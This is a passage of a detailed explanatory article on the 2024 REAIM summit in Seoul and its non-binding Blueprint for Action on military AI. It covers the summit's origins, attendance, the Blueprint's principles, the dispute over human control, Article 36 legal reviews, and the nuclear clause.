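# The 2024 Seoul summit on military AI and its Blueprint for Action

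## What was the Seoul summit, and why was it held?

South Korea hosted the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. REAIM is a series of international conferences on how armed forces develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). The Netherlands and South Korea began the series in The Hague in February 2023, and Spain hosted a third summit in A Coruña in February 2026. Government delegations, companies, academics and civil society organisations attended the Seoul summit. On the second day, 61 states endorsed the Blueprint for Action, a 20-paragraph text that creates no legal duties.

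Seoul had already hosted the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, which dealt with civilian AI and belongs to a different series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. In June, South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) presented the two as separate events when it announced its preparations for REAIM.

### What counts as military AI

The US-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) describes AI as the ability of machines to do tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence, such as recognising patterns or making predictions. Military AI is any such capability used by armed forces, and much of it is unrelated to firing weapons.

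An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. For example, an operator might launch a drone towards a stretch of road, where its camera and software find an armoured vehicle and steer the drone into it. A decision-support system gathers or analyses information, or proposes options, for a person who then makes the decision. In Netherlands and You's *Towards responsible AI in military domain* (2024), the Dutch embassy in Seoul gives the example of a commander who relies on AI to work quickly through complex data before ordering an operation. A logistics tool might read the sensors in a truck's engine and flag the part that is likely to fail next, so that mechanics can replace it in time.

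In *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (2024), written for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Afina records that officials and experts who met to prepare for the Seoul summit named all three kinds, along with electronic warfare, cyber operations, training and intelligence work. The risks differ by use. With decision support, a human still gives the order, and the danger lies in the information the software presents. The embassy warned that biased training data and weak oversight could lead commanders to make poor judgments that cause needless destruction.

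### Why the Netherlands and South Korea wanted a wider forum

Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons at the UN for years. In 2016 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons, set up a Group of Governmental Experts on the subject, which works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The main countries involved were divided in 2024, according to a preview of the Seoul summit in the online law and policy journal Just Security. France and Germany favoured banning autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law (the law governing conduct in armed conflict, including the protection of civilians) and regulating the rest. Japan, India, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed any new binding instrument.

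The deadlock has continued for more than two years since the Seoul summit. The convention's 128 parties met in Geneva in November 2026 but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding text, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia.

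REAIM goes back to a motion in the Dutch parliament in April 2019. A member named Koopmans and several colleagues asked the government to press, with like-minded countries, for a treaty or other binding rules on new potential weapons of mass destruction. Dutch News' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) dates the motion to 2021 and gives its subject as autonomous weapons, but the ministers' letters to parliament, filed under the heading *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* ("International Security Strategy"), are the better authority on both points. The letters also show that the idea changed over time.

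In October 2021, the Dutch foreign minister announced a conference on new technologies and arms control, with AI as its main subject, in the government's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2021). The conference was meant to be a concrete step towards international agreements on military AI, based on existing law. This was much less than the binding rules parliament had asked for. The minister also wanted to preserve the country's technological edge and a level playing field for Dutch companies.

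The Dutch government's letter of July 2022 clarified the scope. The conference would cover the use of force and the preparation and decisions that lead up to it, including decision support as well as weapons. Ministers added that they did not intend to take decisions on autonomous weapons outside the UN convention. They repeated this after the event in a letter of June 2023, which said that REAIM was wider than the UN expert group's mandate and was not an alternative forum for formal negotiations on autonomous weapons. The Netherlands had reason to be careful, since it supports an international ban on autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law, and it went on to chair the expert group from 2024 to 2026.

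Ministers also wanted to involve groups that are not represented in intergovernmental negotiations. In the Dutch government's letter of January 2023, they wrote that companies, universities and civil society had to take part in the discussion because most AI development takes place in the civilian sector.

According to the same letter, the Dutch had approached South Korea, which was willing to co-host. The letters suggest that the Dutch planned first and the Koreans joined later, although the two countries are usually described as joint founders, for instance in *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore. South Korea had its own motives. Its president at the time, Yoon Suk Yeol, wanted the country to lead on AI governance and to act as what his government called a "global pivotal state".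 The country makes advanced memory chips for AI and has a large arms industry. It also opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons, while the Dutch wanted a ban on some of them. The two probably found it easier to work together in a forum with no power to negotiate a treaty, though neither government gave that as a reason.

REAIM's results are therefore political texts, which governments endorse by publicly stating their support. Endorsement involves no ratification, and a government that later ignores the text breaks no law. RSIS argues that such texts are still worthwhile because a binding agreement may not come soon, if at all. A text that many governments support shows what they agree on, and over time it may establish norms that discourage bad behaviour. But experts told The Japan Times (2024) after the Seoul summit that nothing guaranteed that endorsing states would keep to what they had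 supported.

### The Hague, February 2023

The first summit took place on 15 and 16 February 2023. The Dutch government counted about 2,000 attendees from more than 100 countries, including 80 national delegations. The programme had 20 AI demonstrations and either around 35 breakout sessions, according to the Dutch government's *REAIM 2023* (2023), or more than 45, according to the ministers' letter of that June. A film about a fictional use of AI in intelligence work linked the plenary debates, companies demonstrated robot dogs, and Amnesty International asked attendees to sign a petition against killer robots. At the close, governments issued the Call to Action, a non-binding text of 25 paragraphs that mainly urged further dialogue and research. The United States and China both supported it. Brazil, India and South Africa did not, which Just Security attributes to wariness of building norms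 outside the UN. The hosts had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine a year earlier. It was also announced that the Netherlands would set up an expert body, the Global Commission, to advise governments on military AI, and that South Korea would host the next summit.

### The US-led Political Declaration

The United States launched its own text, the Political Declaration, at the Hague summit and revised it that November. The revised version sets out ten measures. Among other things, states should carry out legal reviews of their military AI, put senior officials in charge of high-consequence applications, train users, test systems throughout their working lives, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Endorsing states say that they "will" implement these measures and publish appropriate information about how they do so, but the text is no more binding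 than REAIM's. Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsements on 1 November 2023, according to the Lieber Institute's article on the Political Declaration, and by March 2024 there were 54. That month the State Department hosted a first plenary meeting, with 161 participants from 60 countries, where the endorsing states planned three working groups, as Akin reported in *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). China did not endorse the Declaration. Just Security judged the Declaration more concrete and operational than the Call to Action, and considered its closed meetings an advantage because officials can speak more freely there than in public. South Korean officials conceded before the Blueprint's adoption that it overlapped considerably with the Declaration, Lee reported for Reuters in *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’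 for using AI in the military*. In their view, REAIM also offered a discussion that was open to many kinds of participant and not dominated by any one country.

### Preparing for Seoul

The Dutch and South Korean governments consulted other states at five regional meetings in the first half of 2024. After The Hague, the Dutch had promised to keep talking to countries that had not yet felt able to join the Call to Action, and they expected the meetings to help shape the agenda for Seoul. Afina, who attended all five, gives these dates and hosts.

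| Region | Place | Date (2024) | Regional co-host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | Singapore | 27 February | Singapore |
| South East Europe, Middle East, South Caucasus, Central Asia | Istanbul | 23 May | Türkiye |
| Europe and North America | Online | 30 May | None listed |
| Africa | Nairobi | 6 June | Kenya |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Santiago | 14 June | Chile and Costa Rica |

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva-based organisation, ran a day of forecasting exercises before each of the four in-person consultations, which is why some accounts date the Singapore meeting to 26 and 27 February. In the exercises, officials considered practical problems, such as what follows when a country buys its AI surveillance systems from abroad, and how commanders decide in a tense situation when time is short. In the consultations themselves, governments set out their national positions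 and answered the same questions about the main challenges in their region, how they applied international humanitarian law to military AI, and what should come next.

The regions viewed the subject differently. The Santiago meeting covered policing, border security and organised crime as well as military uses, because those are the pressing security problems in Latin America and the Caribbean. Afina found broad agreement across regions on compliance with international law, the human role in accountability, and the need to help states build expertise. Participants differed on regulatory approaches, which risks to prioritise, and the effort's ultimate goal.

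The consultations reached states that had held back from the process. Officials from 15 countries came to Singapore. *Nairobi hosts first workshop on responsible use of AI in military* (Mwende, 2024) lists Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Morocco, Rwanda and South Africa among the participants in Nairobi. South Africa was one of the three countries that Just Security had singled out for not endorsing the Call to Action.

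The list of hosts also grew. In early June 2024, about 100 days before the summit, South Korea's foreign ministry named only the Netherlands and Singapore as partners. By September, Kenya and the United Kingdom had joined them, giving South Korea four co-hosts.

### How governments drafted the Blueprint

Little has been published about how the Blueprint was drafted. The most informative account is Just Security's preview, which drew on conversations with diplomats and organisers and on a document circulating among them. It reports that a group of 35 countries, including China, negotiated and agreed the text before the summit. It does not name the other 34, nor does it say who wrote the first draft or which passages were disputed. South Korea's foreign ministry did not mention the negotiation in its report on the summit's outcome.

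Other evidence fits the claim that the text was ready beforehand. On the opening day, the South Korean press had already named the document that governments would adopt the next afternoon. The Blueprint's three parts also follow the themes of the summit's three plenary sessions almost word for word, and Just Security had listed those themes before the summit. Delegates in Seoul could discuss the text and decide whether to endorse it, but there is no sign that they rewrote it.

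China helped negotiate the text but did not endorse it. The available accounts do not show whether officials from the 35 had reached an agreement that their governments could still decline, or whether China changed its position late.

The origins of the Call to Action are somewhat better documented. Dutch ministers told parliament in July 2022 that they had begun talks with 17 countries on a possible political outcome. They later said that the text came from about a year and a half of consultations with a group of countries from all regions, and that it also reflected discussions with companies, academics and civil society. South Korea's foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, similarly described the Blueprint as the combined wisdom of governments, academia, industry and civil society in *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul* (2024). He did not explain how those groups had contributed to the wording.

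### Who came

The attendance figures seem inconsistent mainly because they count different things. The most precise figures come from South Korea's foreign ministry, which counted 1,952 participants from 96 countries, including 38 ministerial-level officials. *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), a Korea Herald report carried on the portal Daum, gives these figures. Reuters also reported that 96 countries sent government representatives. The ministry's summary, *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), lists "over 90 states" at the ministerial roundtable, which looks like 96 rounded down.

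The figure of 1,952 covers all attendees, including company staff and academics. Roughly half were government officials. South Korea's Ministry of National Defense put their number at about 1,000, from 90 countries, in *The military application of AI is a double-edged sword... requiring global cooperation* (2024). Some opening-day reports gave the expected total of 2,000. For most purposes, 96 countries and 1,952 people are the figures to use.

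Russia was not among the 96. The organisers excluded it for the second time because of the war in Ukraine, as The Korea Times reported in *Global summit in Seoul calls for guardrails for military use of AI* (2024). The Japan Times mistakenly lists Russia among the participants that refused to back the Blueprint. The other four permanent members of the UN Security Council attended. Just Security counted the absence of a major military power among the limits of the process, along with a lingering perception that REAIM was mainly a Western initiative.

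Just Security had expected more defence ministers than foreign ministers to attend, and took this as a sign that defence ministries were starting to pay attention to military AI. The timing may have helped attract defence ministers, because South Korea had scheduled the summit for the same week as two other defence meetings in Seoul, including a meeting of defence ministers from the UN Command's member states on 10 September.

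### The two days

The summit opened at the Lotte Hotel on Monday 9 September under the theme "Responsible AI for a Safer Tomorrow". Cho told the audience that military AI was "emerging as our strategist, field commander and soldier". The defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, called the technology a double-edged sword and compared an AI-equipped Ukrainian drone to David's slingshot, a remark that The Star quoted in *Summit to set AI military ‘blueprint’* (2024).

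The programme was organised around three plenary sessions, each followed by smaller breakout sessions. The first plenary, on Monday, covered AI's effects on international peace and security, including the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and was followed by 13 breakout sessions. The second, also on Monday, covered how armed forces could put general principles into practice, and was followed by 21. The third, on Tuesday morning, covered future governance. The official total was 47 breakout sessions, which leaves 13 for Tuesday.

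Speakers came from industry and think tanks as well as government. The first day's panellists included the chief of staff of South Korea's air force, a senior official from Singapore's defence ministry, the chief digital and AI officer of the US arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Members of the Global Commission also took part, and a recap by its secretariat, the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS, 2024), lists their sessions. These included panels on bias in military AI, on AI in nuclear command and control (the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack and carry out a decision to use nuclear weapons), on how Australia and France review the legality of new weapons, and on voluntary measures to build confidence between rival states. In two further sessions, the REAIM Talks, technical experts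 explained to policymakers what they should know about AI and how engineers might implement policies.

South Korean companies exhibited military applications of AI in the hotel lobby on both days. The foreign ministry said openly that the exhibition was also meant to promote their products to foreign visitors. The two ministers watched a robot from the state's Agency for Defense Development explore on its own, and the exhibition included models of the country's KF-21 fighter jet. This was an odd setting for a conference about restraint, but it fit South Korea's position as a country that sponsors norms and also sells arms.

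The ministerial roundtable on Tuesday 10 September was the political part of the summit. Cho chaired it and Kim gave the keynote speech. Governments set out their general approaches, priorities and concerns, and the prospects for cooperation. Some urged both caution and speed in the same speech. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, warned that AI could lower the threshold for violence, but added that an army can also suffer badly for leaving a system unused. Kenya's defence minister, Soipan Tuya, said that her country would work with the Netherlands and South Korea on a first UN resolution about military AI.

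At the closing session, Cho presented the Blueprint as the "collective answer" to the Call to Action, and the endorsing states adopted it. Brekelmans told Reuters that the previous year had been more about creating a shared understanding and that governments were now "getting more towards action". China sent a delegation and took part in the roundtable but was not listed among the endorsing states.

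## What does the Blueprint say about responsible military AI?

The Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) describes AI as an "enabling technology" that could transform every part of military affairs, from combat operations and intelligence to training and logistics. The introduction adds that military AI carries humanitarian, legal, security and other risks, and that armed forces should use it responsibly throughout its life cycle and in compliance with international law. The numbered paragraphs that follow address companies, universities, civil society and international organisations as well as states.

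This scope is much wider than autonomous weapons. In Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024), Brianna Rosen, who moderated a panel at the summit, wrote that the debate had moved beyond such weapons and that the principles also apply to logistics, intelligence and decision-making. The text is less specific as a result, because the same sentences have to cover programs that schedule truck repairs and programs that pick out buildings to bomb.

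### Benefits, risks and dangerous uses (paragraphs 1 to 6)

Paragraph 1 says that military AI should maintain international peace, security and stability, and not undermine them. Paragraph 2 lists benefits. AI may give commanders a better picture of a situation and make operations more precise, which could help armed forces comply with international humanitarian law and protect civilians. It may also support peacekeeping and help inspectors monitor arms control agreements, for example by comparing satellite images of a missile base over several months. The Global Commission made a similar case in a paper for the UN and added deterrence, arguing that aggressors may hold back when responsible actors have advanced technology. The Blueprint makes no claim about deterrence.

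In paragraph 3, the Blueprint traces the risks to several sources. A system may have design flaws or produce unintended results because of bias in its data or algorithms, or someone may misuse it. AI may also interact with existing conflicts in ways nobody planned, and here the Blueprint mentions an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict. A faulty warning, for instance, could convince a government that its neighbour is about to attack. If both sides rely on software to respond quickly, each may react to the other's moves before their leaders have time to talk. A government may also use force more readily if it can send machines instead of soldiers. In his closing remarks, Cho warned of "potentially devastating misalignment with human intent", meaning that a system does something other than what people wanted. The closest phrase in the Blueprint is "unintended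 consequences".

The Blueprint explicitly mentions civilians only in its paragraph on benefits. Its list of risks does not include civilian deaths, although the introduction refers to humanitarian risks in general terms.

Paragraph 4 picks out five possible "high impact" applications that deserve particular attention from policymakers:

- Weapons that use AI
- Decision-support systems used in combat
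- Cyber operations
- Electronic warfare, such as jamming an enemy's radios or deceiving its radar
- Information operations, such as spreading propaganda

Carnegie Council adds the nuclear domain to this list, but the Blueprint mentions nuclear weapons only in paragraph 5. The wording "could include" leaves the list open. Being listed has no consequences of its own, as the Blueprint neither bans any of the five nor requires stricter tests for them. The entry on decision support still matters because software that only proposes targets to a person largely falls outside the UN expert group's mandate.

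In paragraph 5, governments stressed the need to keep AI from helping states or terrorist groups acquire weapons of mass destruction. A program could, for example, help someone design a toxic chemical. They also said AI should support disarmament and arms control. The same paragraph contains the clause on human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

Paragraph 6 calls for strong controls to stop "irresponsible actors" from acquiring and misusing harmful military AI. The Blueprint does not identify these actors. Most governments would include terrorist groups, but some might also include states they distrust. The paragraph adds that controls should not undermine fair access to AI for civilian purposes. This caveat probably addresses a concern among developing countries, since hospitals and armies often use the same chips and software.

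### The law and the six principles (paragraphs 7 to 9)

Under paragraph 7, states must develop and use military AI in accordance with international law. It names the UN Charter, which governs when a state may use force, along with international humanitarian law and human rights law. The paragraph creates no new rules, and its phrase "as applicable" leaves existing disputes open, such as how far human rights law applies to soldiers fighting abroad.

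Paragraph 8 stresses the importance of national strategies, standards and legislation but does not call for governments to publish them. Rosen proposed that governments publish these, along with redacted versions of their policies on using AI in decisions about force.

Paragraph 9 contains the six principles at the centre of the text. Governments described the list as not exhaustive.

- 9(a): Military AI should be ethical and human-centric.
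- 9(b): Its use must comply with national and international law.
- 9(c): Humans remain responsible and accountable for its use and effects, and can never transfer this to machines.
- 9(d): Safeguards need to make it reliable and trustworthy by reducing the risk of malfunctions, unintended consequences and bias.
- 9(e): Appropriate human involvement needs to continue through development, deployment and use, with measures on human judgement and control over the use of force.
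- 9(f): Relevant personnel should be able to understand, explain, trace and trust what the system produces, and work on explainability needs to continue.

Rosen called the Blueprint's principles the lowest common denominator of what participants could agree on, and gave 9(a) as an example. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed the other five principles, but not 9(a), in its summary of what being responsible entails.

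### "Appropriate" and "meaningful" human control

Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says on its website that the Blueprint outlines principles to ensure "meaningful human control", but that phrase does not appear in the Blueprint. A few lines earlier, the ministry refers to "appropriate human judgment and control", so its officials may have thought the two phrases meant the same thing, although they have different meanings in the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

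Supporters of meaningful human control want a minimum standard. They generally hold that a person can make a real decision about an attack only with enough information, time and power to intervene, and that states should not use weapons that prevent this. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) links the idea to a user's ability to override the system at any point or switch it off. Before the Seoul summit, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for legal rules on autonomous weapons, objected to any technology that erodes "meaningful human decision-making and control".

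The word "appropriate" sets no minimum level of human involvement. It has been part of US policy since 2012, when the Department of Defense required designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States explained the choice to the UN expert group in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), which describes the term as flexible because the right level of judgement varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within a single weapon. Sometimes less human involvement is better. The Phalanx gun on a warship, for example, can hit an incoming missile faster and more accurately than a human gunner could.

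The same paper distinguishes judgement from control. An operator might control every aspect of a weapon but exercise hardly any judgement, pressing the approval button by reflex each time the software recommends a strike. Conversely, automation can take control away from people and still carry out their intentions, as when a US Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and then returns control to the pilot. This is a good argument against treating a button press as sufficient, but a weaker one against meaningful human control, because supporters add the word "meaningful" to exclude approval by reflex.

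The drawback of "appropriate" is that each state decides for itself what the word requires. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the US government for keeping the phrase in its revised directive without resolving the ambiguity.

No public record explains how governments settled on the wording of 9(e), but it was most likely a compromise. It combines the American "appropriate" and "judgement" with the "control" that other states wanted, and softens the result by requiring only measures that "relate to" them. The UN expert group has discussed a similar formula, "context-appropriate human judgment and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Australia, Brazil, Germany, the United Kingdom and others supported it. Austria and Belgium also supported it but would have preferred to include "meaningful". Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it.

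The US government endorsed the Blueprint but has continued to resist the word "control" at the UN. In March 2026, its delegation rejected "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, as Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani report in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). More than 70 states at that session backed a binding standard of meaningful or context-appropriate control. The US probably found the word easier to accept in Seoul because the Blueprint was not binding and could not turn into a treaty.

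The scope of the Blueprint also helps explain the broader word "involvement". Engineers who choose training data are involved in a military system, but they do not control an attack. Paragraph 9(e) therefore requires involvement for all military AI, and mentions judgement and control only for the use of force. This scope is wider than that of the US Department of Defense's current directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which covers only weapon systems and so probably leaves out software that only proposes targets.

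Other official texts use different terms. In HCSS's *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025), Bode notes that the UN expert group's agreed principles refer to the quality of "human-machine interaction". Some military researchers reject meaningful human control as well. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that it falls short in military settings and holds back useful systems, and proposes "meaningful human command" instead.

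### A targeting system under the six principles

Suppose an army has software that combines drone video, intercepted radio signals and phone locations. Every hour, the software sends a brigade headquarters a list of 20 buildings where it calculates that enemy fighters are present. An intelligence officer checks the list, and the commander decides which buildings to strike.

Such systems already exist. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) describes AI as part of the daily reality of armed conflict, including targeting. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) discusses two systems that Israel has used in Gaza. Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender proposes people. Human analysts vet both systems' proposals, and more senior intelligence officers choose the final targets.

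Under paragraph 9(a) of the Blueprint, the army's system should be ethical and human-centric. This excludes very little, because a government could call the system human-centric if a person approves each strike, if it spares civilians, or if it protects the army's own soldiers.

Paragraph 9(b) has more substance because it brings in existing law. The commander may attack only military objectives, must take feasible precautions, and must not order a strike if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. As the United States pointed out in 2018, the software does not have to make these assessments, so the army can leave them to its officers. The army still has to decide how to apply the law, including how much civilian harm it would accept for a given type of target, and whether the officer sees any information about the families living in a building.

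If the commander strikes a building and it turns out to be a school, 9(c) prevents the army from blaming the software, but it does not establish which person is responsible. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* assigns final responsibility to the user who makes the decision, but also holds engineers responsible for how they develop the system. The state has to divide responsibility among the commander, the intelligence officer, the developers and the officials who approved the purchase, which is difficult when the error comes from a flaw the commander could not have noticed.

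To meet 9(d), the army needs safeguards against errors and bias, but the Blueprint gives no acceptable error rate. If the system is wrong about one building in ten, each hourly list will contain two mistakes on average. A rate that developers measured in one city may not hold in the next, where people live and travel differently. The enemy may also try to deceive the system. Buchan gives the example of someone altering a school bus so that software mistakes it for a military vehicle. The state must decide what error rate it will tolerate, how to measure that rate during a war, and when to withdraw the system.

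Under 9(e), people must remain involved, including through measures on judgement and control over the strike itself. The provision does not specify how long the officer should spend on each building or what evidence the officer should see. At 20 seconds per building, the officer would finish the list in under seven minutes. Mako and Al-Thani repeat reports that Israeli operators often spent about that long on each of Lavender's proposals, and that the system had an error rate of 10 per cent. These figures are second-hand and concern only one army, but they show how little an approval procedure reveals by itself, since analysts and senior officers also reviewed Lavender's proposals. If the standard were meaningful control, critics could argue that 20 seconds is too short for a real decision, but under 9(e) the army could reply that it considers 20 seconds appropriate.

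To satisfy 9(f), the officer should be able to find out why a building is on the list. An adequate answer might be that the software linked three intercepted calls and two armed vehicles to the address. Many modern systems cannot provide such an answer because they use neural networks, a type of software that learns patterns from data, and even the developers cannot always explain how a network reached a result. Governments acknowledged the problem by adding that work on explainability must continue. The army still has to decide who counts as "relevant personnel", how to train them, and whether to use a system that is usually right but whose results cannot be explained. Under 9(f), personnel should also be able to trust the outputs. But an officer who trusts them too much will stop checking them, and the human involvement required by 9(e) will then have little value.

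The US directive is more concrete on this point. As US officials described it in 2018, it requires a weapon to have an interface that trained operators can readily understand and that gives traceable feedback on the system's status, along with clear procedures for turning functions on and off.

### Testing, legal review and innovation (paragraphs 10 to 12)

Paragraph 10 lists practical measures, including testing, continuous monitoring, training, cyber security and national oversight. It also mentions verification, validation and accreditation. Verification checks that engineers built a system to its specification, validation checks that it suits its real task, and accreditation is official approval to use it. States that endorse the Blueprint commit only to discussing the development of such measures, so they have not promised to test anything in a particular way.

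In *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024), Kate Conroy of the Queensland University of Technology concluded that armed forces must test AI together with its human operators to use it responsibly under the Blueprint. Michael Boardman of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory argued in the same document that testers should treat the user as part of the system and test again when the setting changes, if necessary in the theatre of war. The Blueprint does not state this, but the need to test operators and software together follows from the targeting example, because a test of the software alone would not show whether a tired officer catches the two mistakes in 20.

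Paragraph 11 encourages states to develop "effective legal review procedures". Rosen puts this somewhat more strongly, writing that the Blueprint affirms that AI-enabled technologies should undergo legal reviews. The treaty rule behind the idea, which the paragraph does not mention, is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state may not use it if the prohibition covers all circumstances, and must restrict how its forces use it if the prohibition covers only some.

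More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to carry out reviews. The United States and Israel are not parties but conduct reviews anyway, and the US government treats its own as a matter of policy. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes in its guide that Article 36 does not specify how to carry out a review, so either a standing committee or a single official can do it. Because most states appear to have no review procedure, paragraph 11 is more useful than it may look.

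Article 36 reviews work well for a missile because lawyers can study its range, accuracy and warhead, and every missile of that model will behave in much the same way. AI, as RSIS observes, is not a countable, physical weapon, and its uses are much harder to define. For example, an army might buy a language model to summarise maintenance reports, and nobody would call it a weapon. A year later, intelligence staff might use the same unmodified model to analyse intercepted messages and ask it which people to target.

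Lawyers must first decide whether a program falls under Article 36. Buchan uses a common definition of a "means" of warfare as equipment that is not a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. By that definition, Lavender and Gospel need review even though people make the final decisions, but software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not. Israel's Iron Dome air defence system identifies incoming projectiles and fires at them in one continuous process, so he treats all of it as a weapon system. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it may not review some programs that other states would review as means of warfare.

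To get around this problem, Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja suggest in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) that reviewers ask whether international law regulates what a system does, without dwelling on whether it counts as a weapon. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano add that states should review civilian software when they acquire it for use in conflict. The buyer must do its own review even if the seller's government has already done one.

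Frequent updates cause another difficulty, because Article 36 covers only what is "new". Buchan would require a new review after a material change, such as modifying software that defends an army's own networks so that it can attack the enemy's. Making an AI-enabled drone lighter to save fuel would not require one. Australia's defence department goes further and plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life. Goussac and Liivoja compare buying AI to buying a service because suppliers keep changing the product, which makes a single review before purchase a poor fit. A system that keeps learning in the field may have no obvious point at which it becomes new.

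Even a timely review may not give lawyers the information they need. A system may have told soldiers from civilians in tests, but if nobody can explain how it did so, Buchan warns, its compliance may be "more luck than judgement". He suggests that reviewers who remain in doubt impose strict conditions, such as limiting the system to defence or to predictable environments, and refuse approval if those would not be enough. Companies often hold the relevant test data, and Goussac and Liivoja found that contracts and proprietary claims can prevent them from sharing it with the state.

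Paragraph 11 also encourages confidence-building measures and the exchange of good practices. States usually keep their legal reviews secret, which leads others to doubt that they carry them out properly. France has proposed that states exchange information on their review procedures as a confidence-building measure. They could do this without revealing the results or the details of any weapon.

In paragraph 12, governments stated that work on responsible AI can proceed alongside research and innovation without hampering them. This presumably matters most to armed forces that fear falling behind. At Rosen's panel, Paul Lyons of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, said that there was "an innovation race" and that the first mover would set the values. Tess Bridgeman, a former US government lawyer, argued that transparency builds trust and so can speed up adoption. That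 may be true of a reliable system, but tests and legal reviews take time and money, and Goussac and Liivoja note that states are under pressure to buy and deploy military AI faster. Paragraph 12 does not say which should take priority when responsible AI work and innovation conflict.

### Future governance (paragraphs 13 to 20)

The last part of the Blueprint concerns how governments should continue the discussion. They agreed that they need a shared understanding of AI's capabilities, limits and possible military uses (paragraph 13). The discussion should be open to all, since states differ in their security concerns and in how far they have introduced AI into their forces (paragraph 14). Paragraphs 15 and 16 cover capacity-building, or helping states, especially developing countries, acquire the expertise they need. A government without engineers or specialised lawyers cannot test a system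 it buys abroad or contribute much to negotiations on military AI.

Paragraph 17 covers data governance. States should discuss clear policies for collecting, storing, processing, exchanging, deleting and protecting data. In the targeting example, the phone locations might include those of thousands of civilians, and old records could send the commander to a building that fighters left months ago. RSIS named data governance as one of the three most promising points in the Blueprint, but saw obstacles because military data is sensitive and states have no incentive to let outsiders examine it.

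Paragraph 18 of the Blueprint calls for a "flexible, balanced, and realistic approach" that can keep up with the technology. Opponents of a treaty can read this as support for voluntary rules, while supporters of a treaty can point to paragraph 10, which mentions "international normative frameworks" among the subjects for further discussion.

Paragraph 19 acknowledges the Global Commission, the Political Declaration, the UN expert group on autonomous weapons and two UN disarmament bodies, and takes note of a 2023 General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. The Blueprint says these efforts should complement one another and that nothing in it prejudges talks elsewhere. The Geneva meeting on autonomous weapons in November 2026 produced no mandate for a binding text, but states agreed there to spend the next two years drafting an international instrument, according to The Brussels Times'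 *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

In paragraph 20, governments committed to continuing the dialogue and described responsible military AI as "a task of generations".

### What the text does not define or mention

The Blueprint does not define artificial intelligence, although the Political Declaration does. A state could therefore argue that the Blueprint does not cover older automated systems, such as some missile defences. The Blueprint also does not define the military domain, "ethical", "human-centric", "appropriate" or "irresponsible actors". It explains "responsible" only through the open-ended list in paragraph 9.

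Several subjects that are prominent in the wider debate are missing:

- There is no ban on any military use of AI.
- Autonomous weapons appear only in paragraph 19, in the names of the UN expert group and the General Assembly resolution.
- There is no requirement that a person be able to override a system or switch it off. The Political Declaration includes a measure on switching systems off.
- The word "transparency" does not appear, and there is nothing about telling the public which systems an army uses.
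- There is no provision for investigating mistaken attacks or compensating the victims.
- Policing and border security, both of which the Santiago consultation covered, are absent.

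## What does the clause on nuclear weapons require?

The nuclear clause is the second half of paragraph 5. In REAIM's text, governments called it "especially crucial" to keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". They added that this was "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons".

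Under the clause, people should control and take part in the important steps in reaching and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. AI may help with these steps. Much other work on nuclear forces, such as servicing missiles, falls outside the clause.

### The wording, phrase by phrase

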